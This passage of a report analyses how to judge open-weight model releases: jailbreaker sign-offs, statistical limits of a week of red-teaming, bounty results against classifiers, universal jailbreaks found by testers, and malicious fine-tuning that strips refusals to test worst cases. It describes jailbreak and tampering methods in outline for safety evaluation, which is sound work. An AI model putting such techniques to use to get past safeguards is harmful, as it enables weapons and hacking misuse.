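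A workable standard therefore needs to limit the attacker's budget and account for what the same attacker could do without the release. OpenAI set such a limit by assuming that its attacker could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. A model that does poorly need not be withheld from everyone. Tse and colleagues recommend restricted or staged access for risks that are tolerable only with extra precautions. OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab both tested versions of their models stripped of safeguards and still released the weights, so the standard has not ruled out every release in practice. But neither model was at the frontier, where the test would be harder to pass.

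### Is safety a matter of degree?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks no such test can make a sufficiently advanced open-weight model safe. A section of his *AI #179 Part 2* is titled "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This", which he calls a fact about the world. His main reason is that users can easily remove every restriction from such a model. He expects open-weight models to match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's restricted Mythos models, probably within a year. In his view, society could then fix enough vulnerabilities in time, suffer the consequences, or find a way to make the models themselves safe, which he considers impossible.

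His position is less absolute than the title suggests. He accepts that people can disagree about how advanced a model must be before it is unsafe, and admits that the level is higher than he expected. He also accepts that someone might knowingly release an unsafe model because the benefits seem worth it. He prefers to give researchers who need to study a dangerous model's internals access without putting the weights online.

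Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that openness and safety can be compatible. They want better safeguards in the weights, stronger defences in society (such as stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders), and shared standards that become tougher as models become more capable. Thinking Machines Lab similarly holds that a model too risky to open today may become less risky once defenders have prepared for it. Neither thinks the work is finished, and Özcan and colleagues say that without substantial progress, each new open-weight model is an "uncontrolled experiment on the public".

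Both sides expect people to remove refusals and agree that weak models can be safe to publish. They disagree about whether safeguards and outside defences can keep up as models improve. Mowshowitz thinks strengthening defences against a few foreseeable threats will stop working at some point. The other side is betting that defences can improve quickly enough, but has not yet shown this for a model with Mythos-level abilities.

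The answer may differ between biology and hacking. Some dangerous biology depends on specialist facts that a developer can try to keep out of the training data, and laboratories and DNA suppliers offer further chances to stop an attacker. Hacking is harder to separate from useful work, because defenders use the same skills to find and repair flaws. Casper and colleagues list hacking among the abilities for which nobody knows how well filtering the training data would work. Mowshowitz's pessimism is therefore more convincing for a model that is very good at hacking than for one whose main danger is biological knowledge that its developer could have left out.

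## What does a professional jailbreaker's sign-off prove?

Suppose a developer decides whether to publish a model's weights based solely on a sign-off from someone famous for breaking such models. The tester tries to break the model and, if they fail, states that its safeguards are good enough for release. The developer then publishes the weights.

One hosted model has received something close to a sign-off. Before Claude Fable 5 returned in July 2026, researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested its old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That judgement means the safeguards are hard to beat, but it doesn't show that nobody can beat them. Anthropic itself thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

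### Who breaks models for a living

The best-known jailbreaker works under the name Pliny the Liberator. VentureBeat (2024) reported that he posted a prompt that got past GPT-4o's restrictions about four hours after OpenAI released the model on 13 May 2024. He told the outlet that he had started jailbreaking about nine months earlier and did contract work, including some red-teaming. He says he broke gpt-oss within hours of its release in August 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. That July he also claimed to have a technique that works on all models.

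His claims need checking. Shortly after Fable 5 came out in June 2026, he announced that he had "liberated" it and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's reply that some of the answers did not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic said he had got the model past its conversational refusals without defeating the separate classifiers that guard against the worst harms. The company was judging an attack on its own product, so its reply needs checking too.

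Pliny would also be an odd person to ask for a sign-off. He told VentureBeat that he hoped to show people that guardrails are "relatively fruitless endeavors". Latent Space's podcast interview *Jailbreaking AGI* describes BT6, the group of 28 hackers he helps lead. BT6 vets its members for skill and integrity and turns down work if it cannot publish the data.

Other professional testers work for organisations. OpenAI uses the company Irregular to test its models' hacking abilities. FAR.AI, the non-profit that helped test the 21 open-weight models, has a red team that examines models for several developers before release. The UK government has its own testers at the AI Security Institute.

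Independent researchers have fewer ways to get access. OpenAI and Anthropic pay bounties for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), by two experienced red-teamers, one of whom (Gleave) runs FAR.AI, describes the terms. A researcher has to apply, sign a nondisclosure agreement and accept a grade based on criteria that the company keeps private. OpenAI's nondisclosure terms cover "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's forbid participants from discussing jailbreaks without its consent, even ones it has already fixed.

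Anthropic's newer programme, for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking, is much more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing anything, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, but the programme pays nothing. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. When Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, he got only an automated response.

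### What a failed search leaves

A professional jailbreaker's sign-off proves only that this person did not find a weakness in the model on this occasion, whereas a genuine jailbreak would prove that one exists. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how little a failed attempt lowers the chance that a weakness exists.

Suppose there is a 0.95 probability that some jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards, and that the expert would find one with probability 0.8 if it existed. An expert never finds a jailbreak that does not exist, so after a failed search:

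*P(jailbreak exists | expert found none)* = (0.95 × 0.2) / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1) = 0.19 / 0.24 ≈ 0.79

Suppose the expert tests 1,000 models, of which 950 have a weakness and 50 have none. He breaks 760 of the weak ones and misses the other 190, so he approves 240 models. His approval raises the chance that a model is sound from 5 percent to about 21 percent, but an approved model is still much more likely to be weak than sound.

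The starting figure of 0.95 is an assumption, but not a pessimistic one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that FAR.AI has found universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide variety of harmful requests, in models from every frontier developer. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

| Chance that a jailbreak exists, before testing | After an expert who finds 50% fails | After an expert who finds 80% fails | After an expert who finds 95% fails | After an expert who finds 99% fails |
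|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

An expert's failure to jailbreak a model would lower the probability that a jailbreak exists from 0.95 to 0.05 only if the expert succeeds on about 99.7 percent of the models that can be jailbroken. Nobody has measured a jailbreaker's success rate that precisely. A failure by Pliny would be excellent evidence if his technique really works on all models, but in that case he would never fail.

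Hiring more experts helps if their searches are independent. In the same example, adding a second expert who also catches 80 percent of the weak models would lower the probability that an approved model is weak to 0.43, and four such experts would lower it to 0.03. But jailbreakers share techniques and learn from one another, so they are likely to miss the same things. Suppose that 95 of the 950 weak models have only weaknesses that nobody in this circle would ever find. Those 95 would be approved along with the 50 sound models no matter how many of the circle's members tested them, so the probability would never fall below about 0.66.

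### Why the evidence is weaker still for open weights

An attacker who has a model's weights does not need a jailbreak, because for many models removing the refusals takes minutes and costs a few dollars at most. Suppose removal works with probability 0.99, whether or not a jailbreak exists. Before the expert's search, the probability that an attacker can get past the refusals by either method is 1 − (0.05 × 0.01) = 0.9995. The expert's sign-off lowers it only slightly, to 1 − (0.21 × 0.01), or about 0.998.

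A sign-off can indicate how much effort a jailbreak takes, even if it cannot rule one out. That effort matters for a hosted model, where the company can watch for failed attempts. With open weights, though, the attacker will take the easiest route. If editing a model costs $5, it makes no difference whether jailbreaking it takes an hour or a thousand hours. The sign-off is then useful mainly for predicting how the model will behave for people who never alter it.

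The developer of a hosted model can also respond to what testers missed. In July 2026, the week OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol became public, *Policy Pulse*, a newsletter on security research, reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in the model within hours. No sensible tester would have signed off on the absence of jailbreaks. OpenAI relied instead on continuing work. It had used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and it promised to keep searching after launch, to reproduce and mitigate each reported jailbreak, and then to test again.

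Patching is imperfect. VentureBeat wrote that OpenAI had patched the GPT-4o prompt, but Pliny told it that, to his knowledge, nobody had ever fully patched any of his jailbreaks, and that a few retries or changed words usually revived them. Both can be true if a company blocks one wording but not close variants. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more hopeful, and point to methods that let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even an imperfect patch makes an attacker on a hosted service try again where the company can observe the attempts.

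The usual rules for disclosing flaws also depend on someone being able to fix them. In cybersecurity, a researcher traditionally gave the company a few months to repair a flaw before publishing it. For an open-weight model, a jailbreaker's findings are most useful before release, because copies already downloaded would still have the flaw after those months.

### What would make a sign-off meaningful

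A sign-off can still help answer a defined question, but most of its value depends on how narrowly the tester and developer define that question, as the tests of Fable 5 show. SC Media reports the results of a public bounty, and Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* mentions work by the UK institute. 0DIN, a company that runs bounties for flaws in AI systems, published its own count.

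| Who tested Fable 5 | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty participants | No universal jailbreak and two task-specific ones, in about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours | SC Media |
| UK AI Security Institute | Early progress towards a universal jailbreak | Expert Insights |
| 0DIN | At least 11 working jailbreaks before the June suspension cut the test short | 0DIN |
| Pliny | Answers on hacking, chemistry and explosives, which Anthropic disputes | SecurityWeek |
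| Amazon researchers | Several software vulnerabilities and one demonstration of an exploit | Anthropic |

These results can all be true. A developer could truthfully announce that 1,000 hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak while another tester had 11 narrower ones. A sign-off therefore has to state which harms the tester tried to produce and what counted as success. Who chose the requests also matters. The UK institute's red-teamers found a GPT-5.5 jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. That result is damning whoever chose the requests, but if the red-teamers had failed, their result would have covered only the requests OpenAI had included.

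Counting the jailbreaks that work on successive models can be more useful than a single approval, because the counts show whether a developer's safeguards are improving. 0DIN found 130 working jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.7, 91 in Opus 4.8 and at least 11 in Fable 5. Because the last figure is a minimum, the true fall may be smaller. 0DIN also has a commercial interest in this kind of testing.

Testers also need the access that attackers will have. Anthropic's automated attackers could rewind a conversation whenever a safeguard blocked them and try another path, over as many as 400 turns. They succeeded 5.4 percent of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6 percent against Opus 4.8, mostly on simple tasks. Anyone running downloaded weights can rewind too, so testers of an open-weight model need the weights themselves, not the developer's hosted version with its filters.

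Grading is harder to get right because both sides have a stake in the result. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them reason to play down a successful jailbreak, while jailbreakers build their reputations on successes and have reason to exaggerate them. In Gleave's experience, companies listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards. According to Latent Space, Pliny sat out a $30,000 Anthropic challenge after a dispute over interface bugs, faulty judging and what he saw as changing criteria for success. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers publish their grading criteria in enough detail for an expert to apply them, and let testers appeal to an independent specialist. If a company overruled the specialist, its leadership would have to approve the decision and the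 published statistics would include it.

Nondisclosure terms can make a sign-off misleading even when every tester is honest. Suppose a developer hires five jailbreakers, each with the same 80 percent success rate, forbids them to disclose their results, and publishes an approval if any one of them fails. If the five searched independently, about 639 of the 950 weak models in the earlier example would get at least one approval. An approved model would then have a 93 percent chance of being breakable, barely below the 95 percent chance before testing. Readers of a sign-off need to know how many people tested the model and what all of them found. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let nondisclosure agreements cover full prompts and harmful answers. Researchers could still describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could alert governments and other affected developers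 at any time.

Pay affects the result too. A tester who receives a flat fee and hopes for more work has a reason to please the developer. A bounty pays only for success, so participants have no financial reason to hold back, though a small reward may attract little effort. Restrictive terms may drive away the people whose failure to find a jailbreak would be the strongest evidence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote one would-be participant in OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5 who was interested in the subject but thought the nondisclosure agreement was "a lot to ask".

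### Can a jailbreaker tell whether an answer is dangerous?

Getting a model to answer takes different skills from judging the answer. Pliny and his colleague John V describe jailbreaking as 99 percent intuition and a kind of bonding with the model. This approach may be a good way to find out what a model will say, but it does not qualify anyone to decide whether a synthesis route would work. The GPT-4o jailbreak that made headlines in 2024 let users generate explicit lyrics and ask for a diagnosis from an X-ray, which broke OpenAI's rules but would not help anyone commit mass murder.

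In a draft scale for rating hacking jailbreaks, Anthropic scores the two kinds of expertise separately. "Capability gain" measures how far the answers take an attacker beyond existing tools, and whether they would help an expert or only a novice. "Ease of weaponization" measures how much skill with language models someone needs to turn the jailbreak into an attack. The other two scores cover how many different tasks the jailbreak works on and how easily an attacker could learn of it. The scores combine into a level from 0 to 4, but a jailbreak with zero capability gain gets level 0 regardless of its other scores.

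Anthropic illustrates this with the software vulnerability Log4Shell. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021 would have been serious, assuming no other tool could have found it then. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw. The jailbreaker's work would be equally good in both cases, and only someone who knew the state of hacking tools could tell which jailbreak was serious. A jailbreak also scores lower on the scale if it produces many answers of which only some work, since the attacker then needs an expert to pick them out.

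Experts can also disagree about whether a bypass matters, and a jailbreaker's confirmation that it works would not settle that. The US government restricted Fable 5 over the bypass that Amazon's researchers found, but Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, concluded that the bypass amounted to getting the model to repair faulty code, with people doing further work by hand. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, agreed with her that restricting a coding model for this was absurd.

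### Drawing out what the model can do

Jailbreakers are more useful to an open-weight developer as elicitors, people who bring out a model's full capabilities. The developer would give them a helpful-only variant and ask them to get its best performance on dangerous tasks or safe stand-ins. Biologists, chemists or security specialists would then grade the answers without knowing which model or tester produced them, and compare them with what the same tester could get from existing tools. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar division of labour for jailbreak reports, in which an independent clearing house would have outside specialists validate the answers.

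The UK institute already tests some closed models in a comparable way. According to OpenAI, the institute ran hacking exercises on the company's models with the classifiers switched off, to measure the models' underlying capability. It also let the models use the internet to find their own tools, as a real attacker would. OpenAI disclosed the exercises because they led to an incident involving the models' access to the public internet, so this kind of testing needs careful containment.

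An elicitor who fails to get expert-level help from a model still hasn't proved that nobody could. But a success now bears directly on the release decision, because it sets a minimum for what an attacker with the weights could achieve, whereas another jailbreak would only confirm that the refusals can fail. Such an attacker might also train the model further, so the developer would need people who can do that as well as people skilled with prompts.

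## How much can one week of red-teaming show?

A developer with skilled testers and a helpful-only variant still has to decide how long to test. The testers may search for only a week, but once the weights are public, far more people can keep searching for years, using methods that had not been invented when the testers stopped.

### Two hundred failures

Suppose ten testers each make four serious attempts a day, for five days, to get a certain kind of dangerous help from a model, and all 200 attempts fail. If every attempt has the same probability *p* of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is:

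*P(no success)* = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95 percent upper bound on the success rate *p* is the value at which the chance of seeing no successes falls to 5 percent. For 200 failed attempts, it is about 1.5 percent. If the rate were any higher, more than 95 in 100 such weeks would produce at least one success. Dividing 3 by the number of failed attempts gives nearly the same bound.

Much lower rates still matter when the harm is catastrophic. The table shows how often a week of red-teaming would miss them and what would happen in 10,000 attempts after release.

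| True success rate | Chance that all 200 attempts fail | Chance that at least one of 10,000 later attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | Under 0.01% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 13% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 82% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 10% |

With a true rate of 1 in 1,000, the testers would probably find nothing, and the later attackers would succeed about ten times.

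Ten thousand attempts is not many for a popular model. gpt-oss-120b is downloaded about 3 million times a month. If one in 10,000 of those downloads led to a single serious attempt, attackers would match the testers' 200 attempts in about three weeks and reach 10,000 in under three years.

More testing lowers the upper bound, but slowly. The same team would need about 3,000 failed attempts in a row, or 15 weeks of testing, to bring it down to 1 in 1,000. Getting it down to 1 in 10,000 would take nearly three years.

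Automation speeds up red-teaming, and attackers can use it too. The Indian Express's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes red-teamers at the UK's AI Security Institute asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts until it complied.

### Where the calculation breaks down

Real attempts are not independent, because testers reuse ideas and small variations on one idea tend to succeed or fail together. If the 200 attempts were ten ideas with 20 variations each, the testers would have learned about as much as from ten independent attempts, and the upper bound would be 26 percent.

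A model's jailbreak success rate also depends on who is attacking and how. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (July 2026) describes a comparison of four hosted models. FAR.AI combined publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones for each model. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biology or hacking. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random attacks and 385 of the 500 expert-guided ones met that standard, so an expert-guided attack was about 12 times as likely to be a universal jailbreak.

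The same 1,500 attacks produced no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol, which by the formula puts the success rate below 0.2 percent. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its own tests before launch. Both results can be right, because the institute's testers could see how the safeguards classified each attempt, which ordinary users cannot, and OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks they reported before FAR.AI published its results. The 0.2 percent limit therefore applies only to the kinds of attack FAR.AI tried. The institute expects further red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks.

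Attackers also learn from earlier failures and share what works, so their success rate can rise over time. Once someone publishes a working method, that rate may be close to 100 percent for everyone else. New methods also appear after testing ends. A test that ended in 2025 could not have included the automated technique that the UK AI Security Institute announced in February 2026, which generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

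However, professional testers are probably more skilled than most people who would misuse a model, so 10,000 later attempts may be less effective than 10,000 by testers. This difference is less reassuring if even a few of the later attackers are experts.

### What thousands of hours found

Anthropic has run some of the largest published tests of this kind on its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen users' questions to a hosted model and the model's answers. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks because a novice trying to make a weapon would need reliable, detailed answers to many different questions.

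*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a private bounty for breaking a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 actively participated over two months. It offered them up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90 percent confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype was far too strict for ordinary use and would have refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude's website.

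Anthropic then put a guarded version of Claude online for anyone to attack from 3 to 10 February 2025, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part, spending about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, one using a universal jailbreak and another using what Anthropic judged a borderline case. If Anthropic had stopped after five days, it could have truthfully reported that hundreds of people had failed to break the system.

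The two trials don't show exactly how findings grow with effort, because the questions and incentives differed. Anthropic didn't announce cash prizes for the public demonstration until its third day, which may have increased effort later in the week.

Anthropic notes that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. The company also left the filters unchanged all week, though it could have updated them on a live service. Released weights are like the demonstration in this second way, because a developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

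In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's researchers (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) later compared four versions of the classifiers. The oldest screened prompts and answers separately, and the second screened each answer together with its prompt. The third used a low-compute filter to pick out suspicious exchanges for a stronger one, and the fourth used signals from inside the model for that first check. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk flaw if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

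| Version | Testers' queries | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 1,000 queries | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Combined filter | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | None |
| Two-stage filter with internal signals | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | None |

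Even these tests only suggest that the newest version is better than the oldest. Its flaw rate was about a quarter of the oldest version's, but that figure rests on a single flaw found in an estimated 1,736 hours. At the oldest version's rate, testers would have expected to find 3.7 flaws in the same number of queries, and would have found one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance.

The two-stage filter also did less well than its row in the table suggests. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The bounty participants had found none in 569,000 queries.

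### Hours to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. It had found one in every system it had tested by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. For two systems released six months apart, the time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. A publicly known technique worked on the first system, but the testers had to develop a new one for the second. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

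Safeguards against other harms are weaker. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) puts the time needed for a jailbreak at about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies leads the institute's red team, which took six hours to develop the GPT-5.5 jailbreak for hacking in 2026. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how well the final version worked.

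All of these times are well under a week. If a team spends a week testing a model's refusals and filters and finds no universal jailbreak, either the model is better defended than any in the institute's report or the team searched less well than the institute's experts.

These figures concern mainly hosted systems, and most of the protection in Anthropic's trials came from classifiers, which are filters that someone running downloaded weights does not have to use. When Anthropic tried 10,000 automatically generated jailbreaks on a version of Claude, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. The 86 percent figure is more relevant to an open-weight model. Davies reports that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. An open-weight developer would do better to spend the week testing what the model can do once its refusals are gone.

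### What does not fit in a week

Finding out what a model can do may take longer than getting it to answer. The UK institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing hacking ability, and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. In December OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so on the first try. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, with a median time of about 15 hours. At that pace, 12 attempts run one after another would take more than a week.

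Testers can run attempts in parallel, so a developer could run an existing test like this within a week, but could not build one in that time. Testers also tend to make fewer attempts at long tasks, which makes failures less informative. Even if GPT-6.2 Astra had failed all 12 times, the upper bound on its success rate would have been 22 percent.

The institute tested the model without its usual safeguards and advised reading the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for the model's abilities, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). But the test network had no human defenders, so the model's success there does not show that it could break into a well-guarded company.

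Studies with human participants are also hard to fit into a week. They measure uplift directly, by comparing people who use a model with people who don't. In one such study, the UK institute asked non-experts to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those using frontier models as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). In other internal studies, novices carried out difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help. To run such a study, a developer has to recruit participants, give them time to work and have experts assess the results. With only a week, it would have to rely mainly on question sets and automatic grading, which measure what a model knows but not how much it helps a person.

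Testing a model only through prompts does not show what it could do after further training. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* therefore recommends giving auditors full access to the weights and running malicious fine-tuning before release.

### How a model improves after testing

People can make a model more capable without changing its weights, by giving it better instructions, more tools, or software that divides a long job into steps and tracks progress. Developers call this software a scaffold.

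The UK institute spent two weeks improving the scaffold for a leading model on hacking tasks and raised the model's score by nearly 10 percentage points. To reach a 25 percent success rate, the institute's best scaffold processed about 13 percent as much text as an unoptimised one, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make many more attempts. Testers who stopped after one week would have missed some or all of this improvement.

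Over longer periods the gains can be larger. On a public test of software engineering, the institute compared the best models in a basic scaffold with the best systems that outsiders had built around models. The difference was greatest in late 2024, when better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40 percent. Historically, a new model in a basic scaffold did not match the best system built on the previous generation. A developer who tests an open-weight model with simple tools could therefore underestimate it by as much as a generation of progress.

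The gap had narrowed by the institute's most recent tests. The institute does not know whether scaffolds now matter less, the test had become too easy, or outsiders had not yet had time to build good scaffolds for the newest models. It is therefore hard to say how much to allow for later gains, but allowing for none would be a mistake, because people can keep using a model's weights while the tools around them improve.

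### How long developers have tested

OpenAI gave four outside red-teaming organisations access to GPT-5.6 from 3 June 2026 and published its system card on 9 July, just over five weeks later. The testers already had techniques from earlier launches. At the pace of the ten imagined testers, five weeks of failed attempts would lower the upper bound from 1.5 to 0.3 percent. But GPT-5.6 is a hosted model, so OpenAI could keep fixing it after launch.

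OpenAI's open-weight release shows how a developer may treat irreversibility differently. The company had planned to publish the model that became gpt-oss in mid-July 2025, but on 11 July, the week before, its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed it for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. Gizmodo quotes his explanation that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that he gave no new date. OpenAI released the model on 5 August (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*).

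After the announcement, OpenAI had up to 25 more days for testing, and the launch was delayed by about three weeks. Attackers have had much longer since the launch. Leaving the date open was still sensible, because a fixed date would have pressured staff to finish the tests regardless of what they found.

Outside testers may get much less time with an open-weight model. Anyone who began testing Kimi K3 when Moonshot AI launched it as a hosted service had eleven days to warn the company before the release became permanent.

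Well-prepared testers can work quickly. The UK institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it, though the tests may have taken longer because the institute often gets access before launch. The institute also already had staff, methods and simulated networks, which a developer assembling a team for one week would lack.

### What a week is good for

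A week is usually long enough to find gross failures. If one attempt in 20 succeeds, 200 independent attempts will almost certainly include a success. FAR.AI needed only about $58 to find a universal jailbreak in Grok 4.5 and $278 to find one in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Testers with a helpful-only variant of an open-weight model could similarly find out whether it readily gives expert-level help with a weapon or breaks into a simulated network.

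Testers may also find faults that nobody thought to look for. In Anthropic's private bounty, one report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The classifier had detected the harmful answer, but a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens (fragments of text) before the answer stopped.

Short tests can compare model versions if the testers use the same tasks, tools and budget each time. They will show large differences, such as the one between GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, more reliably than small ones. A developer could remove the refusals from its new open-weight model and its last one, then use a short test to check whether the new model is much better at hacking.

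A week of red-teaming is most useful for stopping a bad release. One confirmed success at a task the developer considers unacceptable is enough to block release, however many other attempts failed. A week of failed attempts is a much weaker reason to release the model, so the developer should treat the week as a chance to reject the model early and continue with slower tests if it passes. The developer should also decide before testing which results would block release, because a dangerous finding on the last day will be harder to accept once the company has announced a launch date.

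## How can the worst case be tested before release?

A developer can test the worst case by maliciously fine-tuning its own model and measuring what the altered model can do. OpenAI did this to gpt-oss-120b and published its study on 5 August 2025, the day it released the weights. Thinking Machines Lab ran a lighter version on its Inkling models in July 2026. Neither company relied on prompts alone, because prompts can fail to reveal most of the knowledge in a model.

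### How much prompts can miss

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why testing with prompts sets only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour. People who have the weights can change more than the prompt, and nobody can try every prompt. The vocabulary of gpt-oss has 201,088 tokens, which allows about 10¹⁰⁶ different strings of 20 tokens, and an untested prompt could produce a worse answer than any that testers found.

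To see how much prompts miss, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to suppress biology knowledge that could help with weapons, a process called unlearning. They used eight unlearning methods, saved eight versions from each, and added one public model, for a total of 65. They then attacked every model in 11 ways. Five attacks used only prompts, and the other six were tampering attacks, which alter the model's weights or the signals inside it as it runs.

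The table shows scores on a multiple-choice test of the suppressed knowledge for the original model and the best version from four of the eight methods. Guessing would score about 25 percent.

| Model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
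| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Tampering restored nearly all of the knowledge after representation rerouting, though testers who used only prompts would have concluded that the method had almost erased it. The only method in the table that withstood tampering, tamper attack resistance, had damaged the model so badly that it struggled to write fluent text.

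Tampering can also help estimate how a model will fare against prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet. Che and colleagues used attacks they had held back as a substitute for these. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied an attack known only to the team members who worked with it, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65 models. A fine-tuning test therefore usually gives a cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve, but testers should also try prompts because of the five exceptions.

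The researchers also tried to predict how well the most successful prompt attack would do on each model. Predictions based on both tampering and prompt attacks had a correlation of 0.83 with the actual results, compared with 0.77 for predictions based on prompt attacks alone. Three underlying factors explained 89 percent of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked, which suggests many attacks exploit related weaknesses. If so, a modest but varied set of attacks can substitute for a much larger one.

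All these models came from one small Llama model, and larger ones may behave differently. In a parallel experiment on nine versions trained mostly to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning attacks again tended to outperform prompt attacks, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation. The cautious estimate applies only to prompt attacks. For someone who has the weights, even the best tampering result is only a lower bound on what they could achieve, so it matters how hard the tester tries.

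### How OpenAI played the attacker

Wallace and colleagues tried much harder than most attackers would. They imagined an expert attacker with a seven-figure computing budget, strong training software and the ability to collect specialist data. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own system for training its reasoning models, and few attackers would have anything as good.

The researchers mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. They applied it to a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b.

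They started with anti-refusal training, which rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. This produced the helpful-only variant, which refused almost nothing.

For the biology version, Wallace and colleagues also trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, because browsing had substantially raised earlier models' scores. They added specialist biology questions, with extra practice at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where the model was furthest behind human experts. They think that assembling some of this material took more expertise than a novice would have.

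For the hacking version, the researchers trained the model on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, exercises in which the player exploits a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. The model had a command line, standard security tools and a web browser. The researchers blocked websites that contained solutions and saw no cheating. They kept the professional-level challenges out of training for use as the final test.

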